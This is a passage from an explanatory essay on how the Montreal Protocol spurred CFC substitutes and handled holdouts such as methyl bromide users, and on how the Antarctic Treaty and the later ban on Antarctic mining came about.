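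This makes sense of the timing, and of DuPont's insistence on an international agreement. American limits alone would have cut its sales while European producers went on selling CFCs, as had happened after the ban on sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe's evidence fits a company that saw controls coming and worked out how to profit from them, but it does not show that DuPont wanted CFCs to be regulated in the first place. A company that expected to profit greatly from a ban would not have opposed one for a decade, or asked for a freeze and a 30-year transition. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves give weight to the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

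The profits were also less certain than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices and voted for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used replacement. Some customers found alternatives that did not involve the chemical companies. European spray-can makers first expected to use HCFC-22. Then Johnson Wax and a few others began to advertise "ozone friendly" products, and the rest of the industry followed them to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper and did not harm ozone.

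Electronics firms did something similar with CFC-113, the solvent they used to clean circuit boards. In 1987 they regarded it as essential, chemical companies considered it the hardest CFC to replace, and the US military required its suppliers to use CFC solvents. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced that a cleaner derived from natural products could replace it. Other firms cleaned with water or changed their production so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

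Refrigerator makers waited for the chemical companies, with whom they had long worked closely, to supply a replacement. The environmental group Greenpeace helped bring one to market. In 1992 it persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. The big German manufacturers campaigned against the idea, then adopted it when customers liked it. By 1996 the technology had 90% of the German household market, although safety rules and manufacturers' opposition kept it out of North America.

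Falkner concludes that companies had "technological power", meaning that their decisions about what to develop and sell largely determined which cuts governments thought possible. Governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes to find substitutes, so they relied on companies to tell them what was feasible. They were fortunate that the companies disagreed. When DuPont, Hoechst or AT&T departed from the industry's position, other companies found it harder to claim that faster cuts were impossible.

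### Did the treaty create the substitutes?

Other scholars and journalists have said that substitutes were available before the negotiations, or that the industry supported cuts because it had already found them. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Dugoua (2023) tested whether the treaty instead led companies and scientists to develop them. She listed 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and counted how many American patents and scientific articles mentioned them each year. Both counts were low and roughly flat until 1987, then rose steeply.

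Research on all sorts of chemicals might have grown at that time, so she needed a comparison. She used hazardous air pollutants, a group of industrial chemicals that includes benzene and formaldehyde. They have many of the same kinds of uses as the CFC substitutes but nothing to do with ozone. From these she chose the 28 whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. Her estimate of the treaty's effect is the change in the substitutes' count minus the change in the comparison group's:

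effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

On this measure, each substitute had about 21 more patents a year through 1992 than the pre-treaty average of 5.4, an increase of almost 400%. There were about 13 more articles a year through 1995 than the pre-treaty average of 2.2, an increase of more than 500%.

Those figures probably exaggerate the total amount of new work, because about 40% of the patents mention more than one molecule and can be counted several times. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 substitutes as one group, counted each patent once, and compared the group with a weighted average of other chemicals that had closely tracked it before the treaty. This method, called a synthetic control, gives smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 177% for articles.

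She also looked for signs that companies had been hiding finished inventions. Chemical firms depend on patents because competitors can analyse a product and copy it, so if several had been withholding discoveries, patent filings should have jumped once the treaty was signed. Instead, they rose gradually over the next few years. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and its rival Allied did file some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they may have had a head start on particular technologies. But 87% of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, and these newcomers produced 43% of the patents.

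The treaty's effect on patents is hardest to separate from the effect of the news that followed it. The increase in patents becomes statistically clear in 1989, after the Trends Panel's report and DuPont's promise to give up CFCs. Dugoua identifies six substitutes with purely industrial uses and finds that patents rose sharply for almost all of them, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely cause. But a company that made industrial coolants could also have read the panel's report and expected tighter controls. Dugoua notes that her estimates include the effects of later amendments and of the national laws that implemented the treaty, so they are better evidence for the effect of the whole programme of controls than for that of the 1987 signing alone.

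People disagree partly because they mean different things by "substitute". Chemists had patented some of these compounds in the 1930s, and HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production. For the others, the industry still had to find out whether they were toxic, how to make them cheaply, and how to adapt existing machines to them. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, the main hope for refrigerators, before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990. Progress was rapid when companies had a deadline and rivals trying to meet it first.

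Dugoua uses this history to amend Scott Barrett's theory, in which large treaties succeed only when they achieve little beyond what countries would have done anyway. Barrett's model assumes that the cost of cutting pollution is fixed. If firms learn from the first cuts how to make later ones more cheaply, a modest treaty can lead to an ambitious one. Suppose two rivals can each cut pollution in two steps, and each step would spare the country taking it harm worth 6. Both take the first step, which costs 5, but not the second, which costs 10. If experience with the first step lowers the cost of the second to 5, both will take that as well.

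The Montreal Protocol developed in much this way. The 1987 text required a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century. In London in 1990 governments agreed to end production of them by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Each time, a UN panel that included industry experts had told them technology was advancing faster than expected, and new measurements of ozone loss gave them a reason to use that technology.

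### Why even acting alone paid

The EPA's estimates of how the treaty would affect the United States, reproduced by Sunstein, also help explain why an agreement was needed. Monetary values are in 1985 dollars.

| | Cost to the US | Benefit to the US | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | none | none | 15.7% | 50% |
| US acts alone | $21 billion | $1,373 billion | 10.4% | 49% |
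| World takes part | $21 billion | $3,575 billion | 1.9% | 1.2% |

If the United States had cut CFC use alone, it would have gained about $65 for every dollar spent. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million additional American deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use were halved. But acting alone would mainly have delayed the damage. By 2100 the ozone layer would have been in almost the same condition as if the United States had done nothing, because other countries' emissions would have overtaken its cuts. The treaty made the net benefit $2,202 billion higher than acting alone, at no extra cost.

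After the aerosol ban, the United States left the remaining uses of CFCs unregulated for almost a decade, which is odd if the benefits of acting alone so far exceeded the costs. One reason is that the benefits would have gone to the public, many of them to people not yet born, while the costs would have fallen on companies that could lobby. A treaty removed much of the companies' objection because it also bound their foreign competitors.

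Sunstein believes the cost-benefit figures influenced the US decision. In 1987 the White House budget office opposed strong controls and the EPA wanted them. A separate study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers then found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Benedick called the study "a major break".

Dugoua, who also relies on Benedick, gives another account of the decision, in which President Reagan unexpectedly overruled his own administration. Reagan had twice had skin cancer removed, and some people have suggested that this weighed heavily with him. Nobody can test this claim about his private motives, and he may have cared about both the study and his own experience. But if the decision surprised his officials, the figures alone cannot have settled the argument. The Senate had also pressed him to act, voting 80 to 2 to ask for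 a freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the virtual elimination of the chemicals.

Britain also poses a difficulty for the view that governments simply add up costs and benefits, because its government resisted controls even though its people were at risk of skin cancer too. Sunstein suggests that the Europeans may not have had an accurate idea of their own costs and benefits. It seems at least as likely that ministers could see ICI's losses more easily than cancers several decades away. Sunstein claims only that this calculation mattered in Washington, not that governments always follow such calculations, and the evidence supports that limited claim.

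### Bringing in everyone else

Many countries had much less to gain than the United States. Their people used few CFCs and wanted more refrigerators. Skin cancer from ultraviolet light mainly threatens people with light skin, so preventing it, the main benefit in the American figures, mattered little to much of Asia and Africa. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population were responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. If the poorer countries stayed out of the treaty, factories could move there and undo the cuts made elsewhere.

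The treaty used trade restrictions to make staying out expensive. Its members agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it after about one year, and products containing CFCs after about four. They also threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs, even if none remained in the product, which could have affected a country's electronics exports. A country could escape these penalties without joining if it obeyed the treaty's controls.

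In the FAO's ten-country example, the fourth country stayed out because it was 600 better off outside the agreement. A trade loss of more than 600 would have brought it in. The treaty's trade restrictions also protected companies that invested in substitutes from being undercut by CFC producers in non-member countries.

Poorer countries also got more time. For ten years they could increase their use of CFCs up to a set limit to meet basic domestic needs, and they then had another ten years to cut it by half. The 1987 text was vague about who would pay for the change, and if poorer countries refused to join, rapid growth in their CFC use could ruin the treaty. In London in 1990, the industrialised countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund to cover some of the cost. According to Sunstein, the initial sum was $400 million, which was small compared with the benefits the United States expected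 for itself.

Poorer countries won less on technology. Industrialised countries promised to make the substitutes easier to obtain but refused to require companies to license them. Maxwell and Briscoe count large chemical producers as joint winners from the treaty and small producers, especially in developing countries, as its main losers. The fund helped poorer countries stop using CFCs, but they would often have to buy the replacements from companies that had sold CFCs to rich countries for decades.

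### When the users do not want to switch

Some CFC users delayed the phase-out even when a substitute was ready. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, the year American car makers intended to start introducing air conditioning that used the substitute HFC-134a. About 140 million cars on the road still needed CFCs for servicing. The car makers lobbied the government, which feared that drivers would blame it for higher repair bills and asked DuPont to continue for another year. The request was embarrassing because the government had been urging everyone to stop sooner.

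Methyl bromide caused a much longer delay. Farmers use this gas to kill soil pests before planting, and exporters use it to fumigate goods. It releases bromine, which destroys ozone more effectively than chlorine does. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40% of the world total, and around half of that went on tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California. By the mid-1990s the treaty's scientific advisers thought that ending its use by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other step still available.

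In 1992 the US Clean Air Act required an early phase-out of methyl bromide, so American negotiators asked other countries to stop using the gas by 2000. France and Israel, which both had large producers, objected, and governments agreed only to freeze its use. American growers and the Department of Agriculture had opposed the phase-out from the start, and when they could not prevent it, they sought exemptions. At a meeting in Vienna in 1995 governments provisionally accepted an exemption for "critical agricultural uses", while European delegates complained of bad faith. Governments eventually set a 2005 deadline for industrialised countries. In 2003 the United States threatened to leave the treaty over the issue, and its growers went on using the gas under exemptions well after the deadline.

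The lack of substitutes only partly explains the delay. In 1994 the treaty's technical committee on methyl bromide reported that it had found workable alternatives for more than 90% of the amount used in 1991. Producers on the committee, along with many users, attacked the report when it came out. These producers had no replacement to sell, so they would lose any customer who gave up methyl bromide, whereas DuPont could expect to earn more from a customer who gave up CFCs. The alternatives also varied from farm to farm, so a grower could always argue that what worked elsewhere would not work in his soil.

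The growers were few, they stood to lose a great deal, and a government department supported them. They also faced far less public pressure than there had been over CFCs. Because the cases differ in all these ways, we cannot determine from the comparison which difference mattered most. The car makers' reprieve suggests that political access can delay a phase-out even when a substitute exists and the main producer wants to stop, but that delay lasted only a year.

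The growers got more time partly because the exemption rules for methyl bromide were more generous than those for CFCs. To keep using a CFC, a government had to show that the use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. It could show this for asthma inhalers, but not plausibly for strawberries. For methyl bromide, governments agreed to consider how a ban would affect the individual user's market, and growers could meet that test by showing that the alternatives would cost them too much.

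## Why did Cold War rivals agree to share Antarctica?

Most of what the Antarctic Treaty banned was not yet happening, so it needed no substitute chemicals or new machinery. Nobody had set off or planned a nuclear explosion in Antarctica, and nobody kept missiles there. The twelve governments that signed in 1959 mainly gave up things they might have wanted to do later. They still had to deal with who owned the continent, and the talks nearly failed over a kind of nuclear explosion that none of them intended to carry out.

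### What each government wanted

Between 1908 and 1943 seven countries claimed about three-quarters of Antarctica, as the geographer Klaus Dodds recounts in *The 1959 Antarctic Treaty* (2010). Australia, France, New Zealand and Norway claimed separate sectors. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped around the Antarctic Peninsula, which reaches towards South America, and none of the three countries accepted the others' claims. British and Argentine parties clashed at Hope Bay, on the peninsula, in 1952.

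Argentina, Australia, Chile and France were the most rigid about sovereignty, while only New Zealand considered giving up its claim. Britain wanted to keep a presence but spend less on it, and in 1958 its government discussed leaving altogether.

The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims and recognised none, but each reserved the right to make one later. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), the Americans planned to announce a "total definitive U.S. claim" after a worldwide research programme had ended. The Soviet Union insisted on taking part in any arrangement for running the continent.

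Soviet plans for research stations alarmed Australia, which claimed the land where some of them would stand. Its newspapers warned of "Reds on the ice" and secret missile bases. Herman Phleger, the lawyer who led the American delegation in 1959, later recalled a similar worry in Washington, because missiles based in Antarctica with a range of 2,500 miles could reach Australia, New Zealand, southern Africa and South America. But Admiral Arleigh Burke, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that bases there were practical.

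The historian Peter Beck, in *Fifty years on*, concludes that governments cared less about using Antarctica for war than about denying it to the other side. This made a bargain possible, because a government that had no use for a military base there could promise not to build one, as long as its rival made the same promise and it could check that the promise was kept.

### Eighteen months of shared research

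The International Geophysical Year was an eighteen-month programme of research on the Earth that ended in December 1958. Sixty-seven countries took part, twelve of them in Antarctica. Those twelve governments agreed that scientists could put stations where the research required, regardless of who claimed the land, and that their work would not affect territorial claims. The Americans built at the South Pole and the Soviets at the Pole of Inaccessibility, the hardest place on the continent to reach. Britain's new stations included Halley Bay, whose ozone readings later revealed the ozone hole.

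Argentina, Australia and Chile disliked having foreign stations on land they considered theirs. Dodds argues that they tolerated them because the arrangement was temporary. When governments extended the programme, they added only a year.

The programme also left Soviet stations on the ice, and nobody knew what would happen when the truce over claims ran out. The US Navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, in territory that New Zealand claimed. Burke worried that the United States might be "building a house on someone else's lot", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion* of 10 January 1958. Robert Murphy, a senior diplomat, pointed out at the same meeting that if the Soviets used their research to justify a claim, the United States would not know what to claim in reply.

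### The decision to invite the Soviet Union

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the Soviets out of any Antarctic administration and to claim as much land as possible. Paul Daniels, the diplomat in charge of Antarctic policy, replied that the Soviets would probably keep their bases whatever happened, and that an international regime would at least let other countries monitor them.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles settled the argument at a National Security Council (1958) meeting on 6 March. He said he had at first agreed with the chiefs, but had come to see that most of the other countries would not support excluding the Soviets and that only force could remove them. A wide American claim would also set off rival claims. Donald Quarles, the acting defence secretary, observed that everyone wanted to exclude the Soviets but agreed it was impossible.

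India gave the Americans another reason to act. In 1956 it proposed that the United Nations take up the future of Antarctica and that governments ban nuclear tests there. It feared that explosions could dislodge the ice cap and stop the monsoon. Countries with claims in Antarctica pressed India to drop the idea. India never put its proposal before the General Assembly, but it raised the subject again in 1958. *Cold Calculations* (Ryan Musto, 2017), a history based on archives in several countries, finds that Washington chose to negotiate outside the United Nations partly to keep the non-aligned countries of Africa and Asia out of the decision.

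The United States approached eleven governments on 24 March 1958, and on 3 May President Eisenhower formally invited them to a conference. They were the seven countries with territorial claims in Antarctica, plus the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. The United States justified the list by saying that all of them had taken part in the research programme. All eleven accepted. Paul Berkman's *Common interests in the international space of Antarctica* counts about sixty secret meetings between delegates before the conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959.

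The timing of the treaty helped. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had visited the United States in September, and Western delegates found his diplomats unusually friendly. The treaty was signed on 1 December. About five months later, the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and relations collapsed.

### How the treaty works

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty limits Antarctica to peaceful uses. It allows soldiers and military equipment to support research, so the US Navy could keep supplying its stations. Articles II and III continue the freedom of research that scientists had during the International Geophysical Year, and require governments to exchange plans, staff and results as far as practical.

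Article IV, which let claimants and their opponents sign without conceding anything, also forbids new or larger claims. Without it, the Soviets might have cited their years at a station in the Australian sector as grounds for owning the land, and Australia might have weakened its own claim by tolerating them. The article let Australia leave the station alone without that risk. The United States had to drop its plan to announce a claim but kept whatever basis for one it already had.

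Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste in Antarctica but allows reactors. The Americans ran one at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972, with 438 recorded malfunctions. If all the governments with a vote under the treaty later join a wider agreement on nuclear energy, that agreement's rules will apply in Antarctica too.

The treaty gives a vote to the original twelve governments and to later members that qualify through their research. These consultative parties can adopt a measure only if all of them approve it. Under Article VII, each can appoint its own citizens as observers. The host cannot refuse to let them enter any station at any time, examine the equipment, or inspect ships and aircraft where they load or unload. Governments must also give notice of their expeditions, their stations and any military personnel they send. The Soviet Union later rejected equally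 open inspections in outer space, as Musto (2019) notes in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*.

Argentina and Chile were nervous about their claims and wanted the treaty to last only ten years, according to Americas Quarterly's *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions*. They got the right to call a review conference after thirty years. Many people, including Daniels, later took this to mean the treaty would expire in 1991, but the text published by the United Nations sets no end date.

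### Who pressed for the nuclear ban?

In Washington, Argentina led the push for a nuclear ban. All the delegations agreed from the start that peaceful use ruled out weapons tests. On 19 October Argentina surprised them by proposing to ban every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. The United States objected because its Atomic Energy Commission was studying "peaceful nuclear explosions", which enthusiasts hoped to use for digging canals, deepening harbours and reaching minerals. Phleger argued that a treaty to protect scientific freedom should not forbid a possible scientific tool. Britain, France and, at first, the Soviet Union also opposed the proposal, and Argentina withdrew it the next day.

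The other southern delegations kept pressing the issue. Australia warned that the wind would carry fallout from Antarctica over its population, though it was allowing Britain to test nuclear weapons on Australian soil. On 28 October Argentina and Australia offered a compromise that would permit peaceful explosions after notice and consultation. Every delegation accepted except the Soviet one, which wanted a complete ban or none and objected that nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test.

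On 10 November Argentina's Congress voted for a complete ban, and the Argentine delegation adopted that position the next day. The Soviets kept changing their terms, and the Americans began to fear they meant to wreck the treaty. On 24 November Phleger gave way, "solely for the sake of obtaining a treaty", and four days later all twelve delegations agreed on the text of Article V.

Musto credits Argentina with doing the most to secure the ban, but thinks the erratic Soviet position did more than anything else to change American minds. Agreeing also became easier when American officials realised, late in the talks, that they would be giving up little, because the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown any particular interest in explosions in Antarctica.

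Public fear of fallout also mattered, although it is hard to say how much. Argentine officials told Maurice Bernbaum, an American diplomat in Buenos Aires, that people were still upset about nuclear tests the United States had carried out over the South Atlantic in 1958. Bernbaum suspected the foreign ministry and the armed forces of stirring up the alarm, and he noted that elections were due in March. Even if he was right, the fear gave Argentina's negotiators a reason to hold out, because politicians expected voters to act on it.

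Moore (2008) gives the anti-nuclear movement of the time much of the credit for the ban, and Musto's account of the conference supports this, at least for Argentina. Moore also says that the United States had hoped to keep the right to conduct nuclear tests. If this means weapons tests, Musto's account does not support it, because no delegation defended them.

### Did scientists make the treaty?

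Many people besides earth scientists had argued since 1910 for putting Antarctica under international control. Bulkeley (2009), in *The political origins of the Antarctic Treaty*, complains that a popular account of the treaty neglects them and flatters earth scientists. According to that account, scientists from rival countries worked together so well during the International Geophysical Year that their governments made the arrangement permanent. Bulkeley calls this a "creation myth" that contains an important truth and a good deal of misinformation.

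Scientific cooperation was part of the reason. The research programme determined which countries came to the conference, and Article II of the treaty names it as the model for scientific freedom. Countries with territorial claims had also seen that foreign stations could operate on the land without their losing those claims. Berkman calls science the basis of a bridge between the superpowers, and a 2021 paper for the Parliament of Australia argues that the programme's success gave polar science political leverage.

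That leverage is hard to see in the American records from early 1958, when the government made its main decision. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion* of 24 January 1958 records Daniels telling the Joint Chiefs that American scientists generally favoured international control. Burke replied that scientists usually did, and that this was not always for the best. The director of the National Science Foundation attended the National Security Council's discussion in March, but the minutes record no remarks by him on Antarctica. Dulles, Burke and Quarles discussed Soviet bases, territorial claims and whether anyone could enforce an agreement.

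Dodds goes further and argues that science helped cause the trouble. In the 1940s and 1950s Argentina, Britain and Chile fought what he calls a "science war" over the Antarctic Peninsula. Each country mapped and surveyed the peninsula to show that it knew the land best and so had the best claim. In July 1959 Henry Dater of the State Department described American activity on the continent in similar terms. National prestige was at stake, he wrote, and science was "the shield behind which these activities are carried out".

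Governments could use surveys to support territorial claims as well as to cooperate. Article IV removed the territorial incentive by providing that no new survey or station could strengthen a claim. Diplomats contributed more to the article than scientists did. Chile had already advocated suspending the territorial dispute, and *History of United States Policy in Antarctica* (Reynolds, 1963), written for the State Department, gives Daniels much of the credit for bringing the conference about. Scientists made agreement easier because they had already tried out the arrangement, but there is little sign in the records that they persuaded governments to want an agreement. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, thought that a "fear of chaos" over claims had been a principal motive.

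### Little to lose and little publicity

Antarctica had no industry on land that the treaty would shut down. Whales and seals were valuable, but whalers worked at sea, and Article VI preserves every country's rights on the high seas. People speculated about coal, oil, gas and uranium, but nobody was extracting them. The treaty does not mention minerals, and governments did not agree to ban mining until 1991. The treaty therefore threatened no company's business the way limits on CFCs threatened DuPont's and ICI's. If prospectors had found an oil field on the peninsula in the 1950s, Argentina, Britain and Chile would probably have been much less willing to leave its ownership unsettled.

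Governments also didn't face a public campaign like the one against spray cans. The preparatory talks were secret, and in the autumn of 1959 Argentina's president, Arturo Frondizi, told Bernbaum that public comment on the treaty had been "limited and unemotional". Concern about fallout soon changed that, but not all Argentines who cared about Antarctica wanted to share it. After the signing, politicians and newspapers accused Frondizi of giving away national territory, and Argentina came close to rejecting the treaty. In the US Senate, Clair Engle of California opposed it because the United States might one day want to test weapons in Antarctica or melt the ice.

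The secrecy probably made it easier to compromise on claims, since diplomats did not have to defend each concession at home. The lack of public attention would also have made it easy for governments to do nothing. They acted because they feared each other, and public pressure had a clear effect only on Article V.

### Whom the scientists spoke for

The American scientists who favoured international control wanted a continent where they could work freely, and everyone else benefited if it also stayed free of weapons and fallout. But they did not speak for countries that had no scientists there. Three years before the conference, India had asked for a ban on nuclear tests on behalf of people who depended on the monsoon, but it was not invited. By the 1980s Malaysia and other former colonies were complaining at the United Nations that a small group of countries had taken it upon themselves to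 decide the continent's future.

Scientists gained access to all of Antarctica, the use of military ships and aircraft, and a lasting argument for public funding. Dodds writes that the treaty saved Antarctic science in Britain, because officials who saw little value in the territorial claim were more willing to pay for research. British ministers again discussed withdrawing in the early 1960s. If they had withdrawn, the ozone record at Halley Bay would probably have ended about two decades before it revealed the ozone hole.

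## Who stopped mining in Antarctica?

The members of the Antarctic Treaty began discussing minerals in the 1970s with the aim of regulating mining, and in 1988 they finished a convention that would have allowed it under strict conditions. The convention never took effect, and in 1991 the same governments banned mining. Environmental groups had been asking for a ban for years, but it became possible only when the prime ministers of Australia and France rejected the convention, which could not take effect without their countries.

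### The mining convention of 1988

Treaty governments began discussing Antarctic minerals in the early 1970s, according to Yoshida's *Adoption of the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. In 1981 they decided to draft binding rules, which they then spent six years negotiating. On 2 June 1988, in Wellington, 20 governments with a vote under the treaty and 13 without one adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA).

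Nobody had found a deposit worth mining. That was a good reason to negotiate early, because governments could agree more easily on how to handle oil before any of them knew where it was. *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a 1989 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, calls CRAMRA a compromise shaped largely by the seven territorial claims and other countries' refusal to accept them.

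CRAMRA divided mining into stages. A company could prospect once its government had given notice. Before anyone could explore an area more thoroughly, every member of a new commission had to agree to open it. A smaller committee would then set the terms and issue permits, first for exploration and later for extraction. Its members would include any country that claimed the area, along with the United States and the Soviet Union.

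Supporters could call this close to a ban, because a single government could keep an area closed to mining. Opponents could reply that it made mining legal and gave companies a procedure to follow. Both descriptions were accurate, but the two sides disagreed about whether governments that had spent years designing permits would keep refusing to issue them.

The claims also affected who could block CRAMRA. Sixteen of the 20 voting governments had to ratify it, including every country needed to set up the committees for each part of the continent, which in practice meant all seven claimants and both superpowers. Australia or France could therefore stop the convention alone, while Belgium could not. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's official status page, *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, lists 19 signatures and no ratifications.

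### From empty ice to a living continent

A campaign to save Antarctica needed people to believe the continent had something worth saving. The historian Alessandro Antonello has studied how that idea took hold, and *The geopolitics of Antarctica* (Needham, 2019) summarises his work. Antonello finds that only one subparagraph of the 1959 treaty directly mentions conservation. The diplomats who wrote the treaty thought of Antarctica mainly as ice and rock, a place for physical science.

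Over the next two decades governments and scientists came to treat the continent as living and fragile. They agreed on measures to protect its animals and plants in 1964, a convention on seals in 1972 and a convention on marine life in 1980. In Antonello's account, the treaty states and their scientists pursued conservation not only out of love of nature but also to strengthen their own position and build an "exclusive" space for themselves. Protecting wildlife gave these governments a better answer to outsiders who asked what right they had to run a continent.

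Those governments negotiated over minerals during the same years, so they were planning for mines in a place they had officially recognised as fragile. Campaigners could point out this contradiction without having to prove that Antarctica was worth protecting.

### Campaigners without a vote

The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), an alliance of environmental organisations, formed in the late 1970s. It lobbied delegations, published a newsletter at their meetings and asked governments to make the continent a "world park". Dodds notes that environmental groups disputed the treaty members' right to decide how Antarctica and the Southern Ocean would be exploited.

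Greenpeace went further and opened its own base on Ross Island in 1987. A few people lived there through each winter until the group removed the base about five years later. They visited government stations, including the large American one at McMurdo, and publicised the waste they found. The base could not earn Greenpeace a vote under the treaty, as a station could for a government, but it let the group describe conditions that few outsiders had seen.

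In France, the ocean explorer and film-maker Jacques Cousteau gathered more than a million signatures against the convention. Television had made him one of the best-known people in the country, and he lobbied politicians in both Paris and Washington.

Malaysia objected instead that the treaty's members would decide who could mine and who would profit. In 1982 its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica should belong to the whole international community, and Malaysia then raised the subject there every year. It did not ask for a mining ban at first.

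The treaty governments gave India and Brazil a vote in 1983 and China in 1985, which made the charge harder to sustain. They also wrote into CRAMRA's preamble that mining should be open to every state that accepts the rules, and that the rules should take account of developing countries' special situation. The negotiators had evidently heard the criticism, though they kept control of the decisions. By the end of 1989 the General Assembly was calling for a ban on mining.

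### Why Australia and France refused

Two oil spills happened between the adoption of CRAMRA and Australia's decision to reject it. In January 1989 the *Bahía Paraíso*, an Argentine supply ship that also carried tourists, ran aground near an American station on the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked roughly 600,000 litres of fuel. In March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about sixty times as much. Newspapers and television showed dying seabirds for weeks.

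The two spills made it easy to imagine what an oil industry could do to a cold coast that clean-up crews could hardly reach, although neither accident involved a mine and a mining ban would not have kept the Argentine ship off the rocks. The spills probably affected the timing more than the substance, since campaigners had made their case before 1989 and some Australian officials already had other objections.

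On 22 May 1989 Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced that Australia would not sign CRAMRA, which his own foreign ministry had helped to negotiate, and would seek a ban on mining instead. The Treasury, under Paul Keating, disliked the convention for mainly economic reasons. Australia claims about 42% of Antarctica, and the convention would have let an international committee license mines there without guaranteeing Australia any of the income. Australia also exported minerals, and subsidised foreign mines in Antarctica might one day compete with its own.

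A ban removed both worries. Australia could not profit from the minerals under its claim, but neither could anyone else. Australia also gave up no territory, because Article IV of the 1959 treaty protects existing claims.

Hawke also had voters to consider. Nine days before his announcement, Green candidates had won five seats in Tasmania's parliament. Australians rank candidates in order of preference, and Labor was likely to need the second preferences of environmentally minded voters at the next federal election. This gave those voters leverage over Hawke that they could not have gained by petitioning the treaty's members as a group. His environmental, financial and electoral reasons all favoured refusing, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most, or whether he would have refused without pressure from those voters.

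In France, Prime Minister Michel Rocard faced Cousteau's petition, and no French oil or mining company had a large stake in the outcome. France also had a territorial claim, and therefore a veto. In August 1989 Hawke and Rocard issued a joint statement in favour of full protection for the Antarctic environment, and their governments put a proposal to the other treaty members that autumn. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, the Australian government's own account, credits Australia, joined by France, with a pivotal part in what followed. The ratification rules support this account, though it flatters Australia.

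### From a refusal to a ban

A refusal could stop CRAMRA, but a mining ban needed the agreement of every voting government. These included Britain, Japan and the United States, which had all wanted the convention.

Hawke and Rocard had changed the choice governments faced. While CRAMRA could still take effect, a government could prefer regulated mining to a ban. Once it had failed, the alternative to a ban was no binding rules, and a discovery could then set off the scramble the convention was meant to prevent. Governments also gave up very little by accepting a ban. No company was mining in Antarctica, and oil prices had fallen steeply in the mid-1980s, so nobody expected to start soon. In 1990 the US Congress forbade Americans to mine there while governments worked on a new agreement.

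Governments adopted the Madrid Protocol to the Antarctic Treaty on 4 October 1991 (Centre for International Law, *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, 1991). Article 7 prohibits all mineral resource activity except scientific research. Australia had passed its own mining ban in 1991, and the Australian Government's *Antarctic (Environment Protection) Legislation* (1992) replaced that ban with a law that put the Protocol into effect. The Protocol entered into force on 14 January 1998, after every government that had a vote in 1991 had ratified it.

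The ban also served the treaty members' interest in staying in charge. Dodds thinks it did much to restore the authority of the governments that Malaysia had criticized. They still decided Antarctica's future among themselves, but they could no longer be accused of dividing up its minerals.

The exemption for research can allow surveys that also show a government where it would want to drill. During the CRAMRA years, treaty governments recognised that geologists sometimes use methods almost indistinguishable from those of prospecting, and they relied on advance notice and free publication of the results to tell the two activities apart. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025), a sardonic account of that year's treaty meeting, reports that Russia now claims credit for most of the marine surveys of East Antarctica's possible oil and gas.

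### What changes in 2048

The mining ban has no expiry date, though journalists often write that it expires in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* traces the mistake to Article 25, a general review clause that applies from 50 years after the Protocol took effect. The error is common enough that the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *ATCM XLV Final Report* (2023) has an appendix on changing the description of the ban on the Secretariat's website.

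Until January 2048, governments can change the Protocol only if every consultative party, meaning every government with a vote, agrees. After that, any one of them can call a review conference, but nobody has to. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty sets out what such a conference would need in order to change the text:

- a majority of all the parties must vote for the change, including three-quarters of the 26 consultative parties of 1991, which works out at 20 of them;
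- all 26 must then ratify it before it takes effect;
- a binding set of rules on Antarctic mining must be in force before the ban can end.

To lift the ban, governments would have to negotiate another agreement like CRAMRA, and any of the 26 could block it, as Australia and France blocked the first one.

The one way around this is to leave the Protocol. If a conference adopts a change to the ban and the change has not taken effect three years later, any party may give notice and leave two years after that. The United States held out in 1991 for an easier way to revisit the ban, and this exit was part of the compromise. One government could not use it alone, because 20 of the original 26 would first have to vote for the change. But if that many wanted mining, the rest could delay it but could not keep them in the Protocol.

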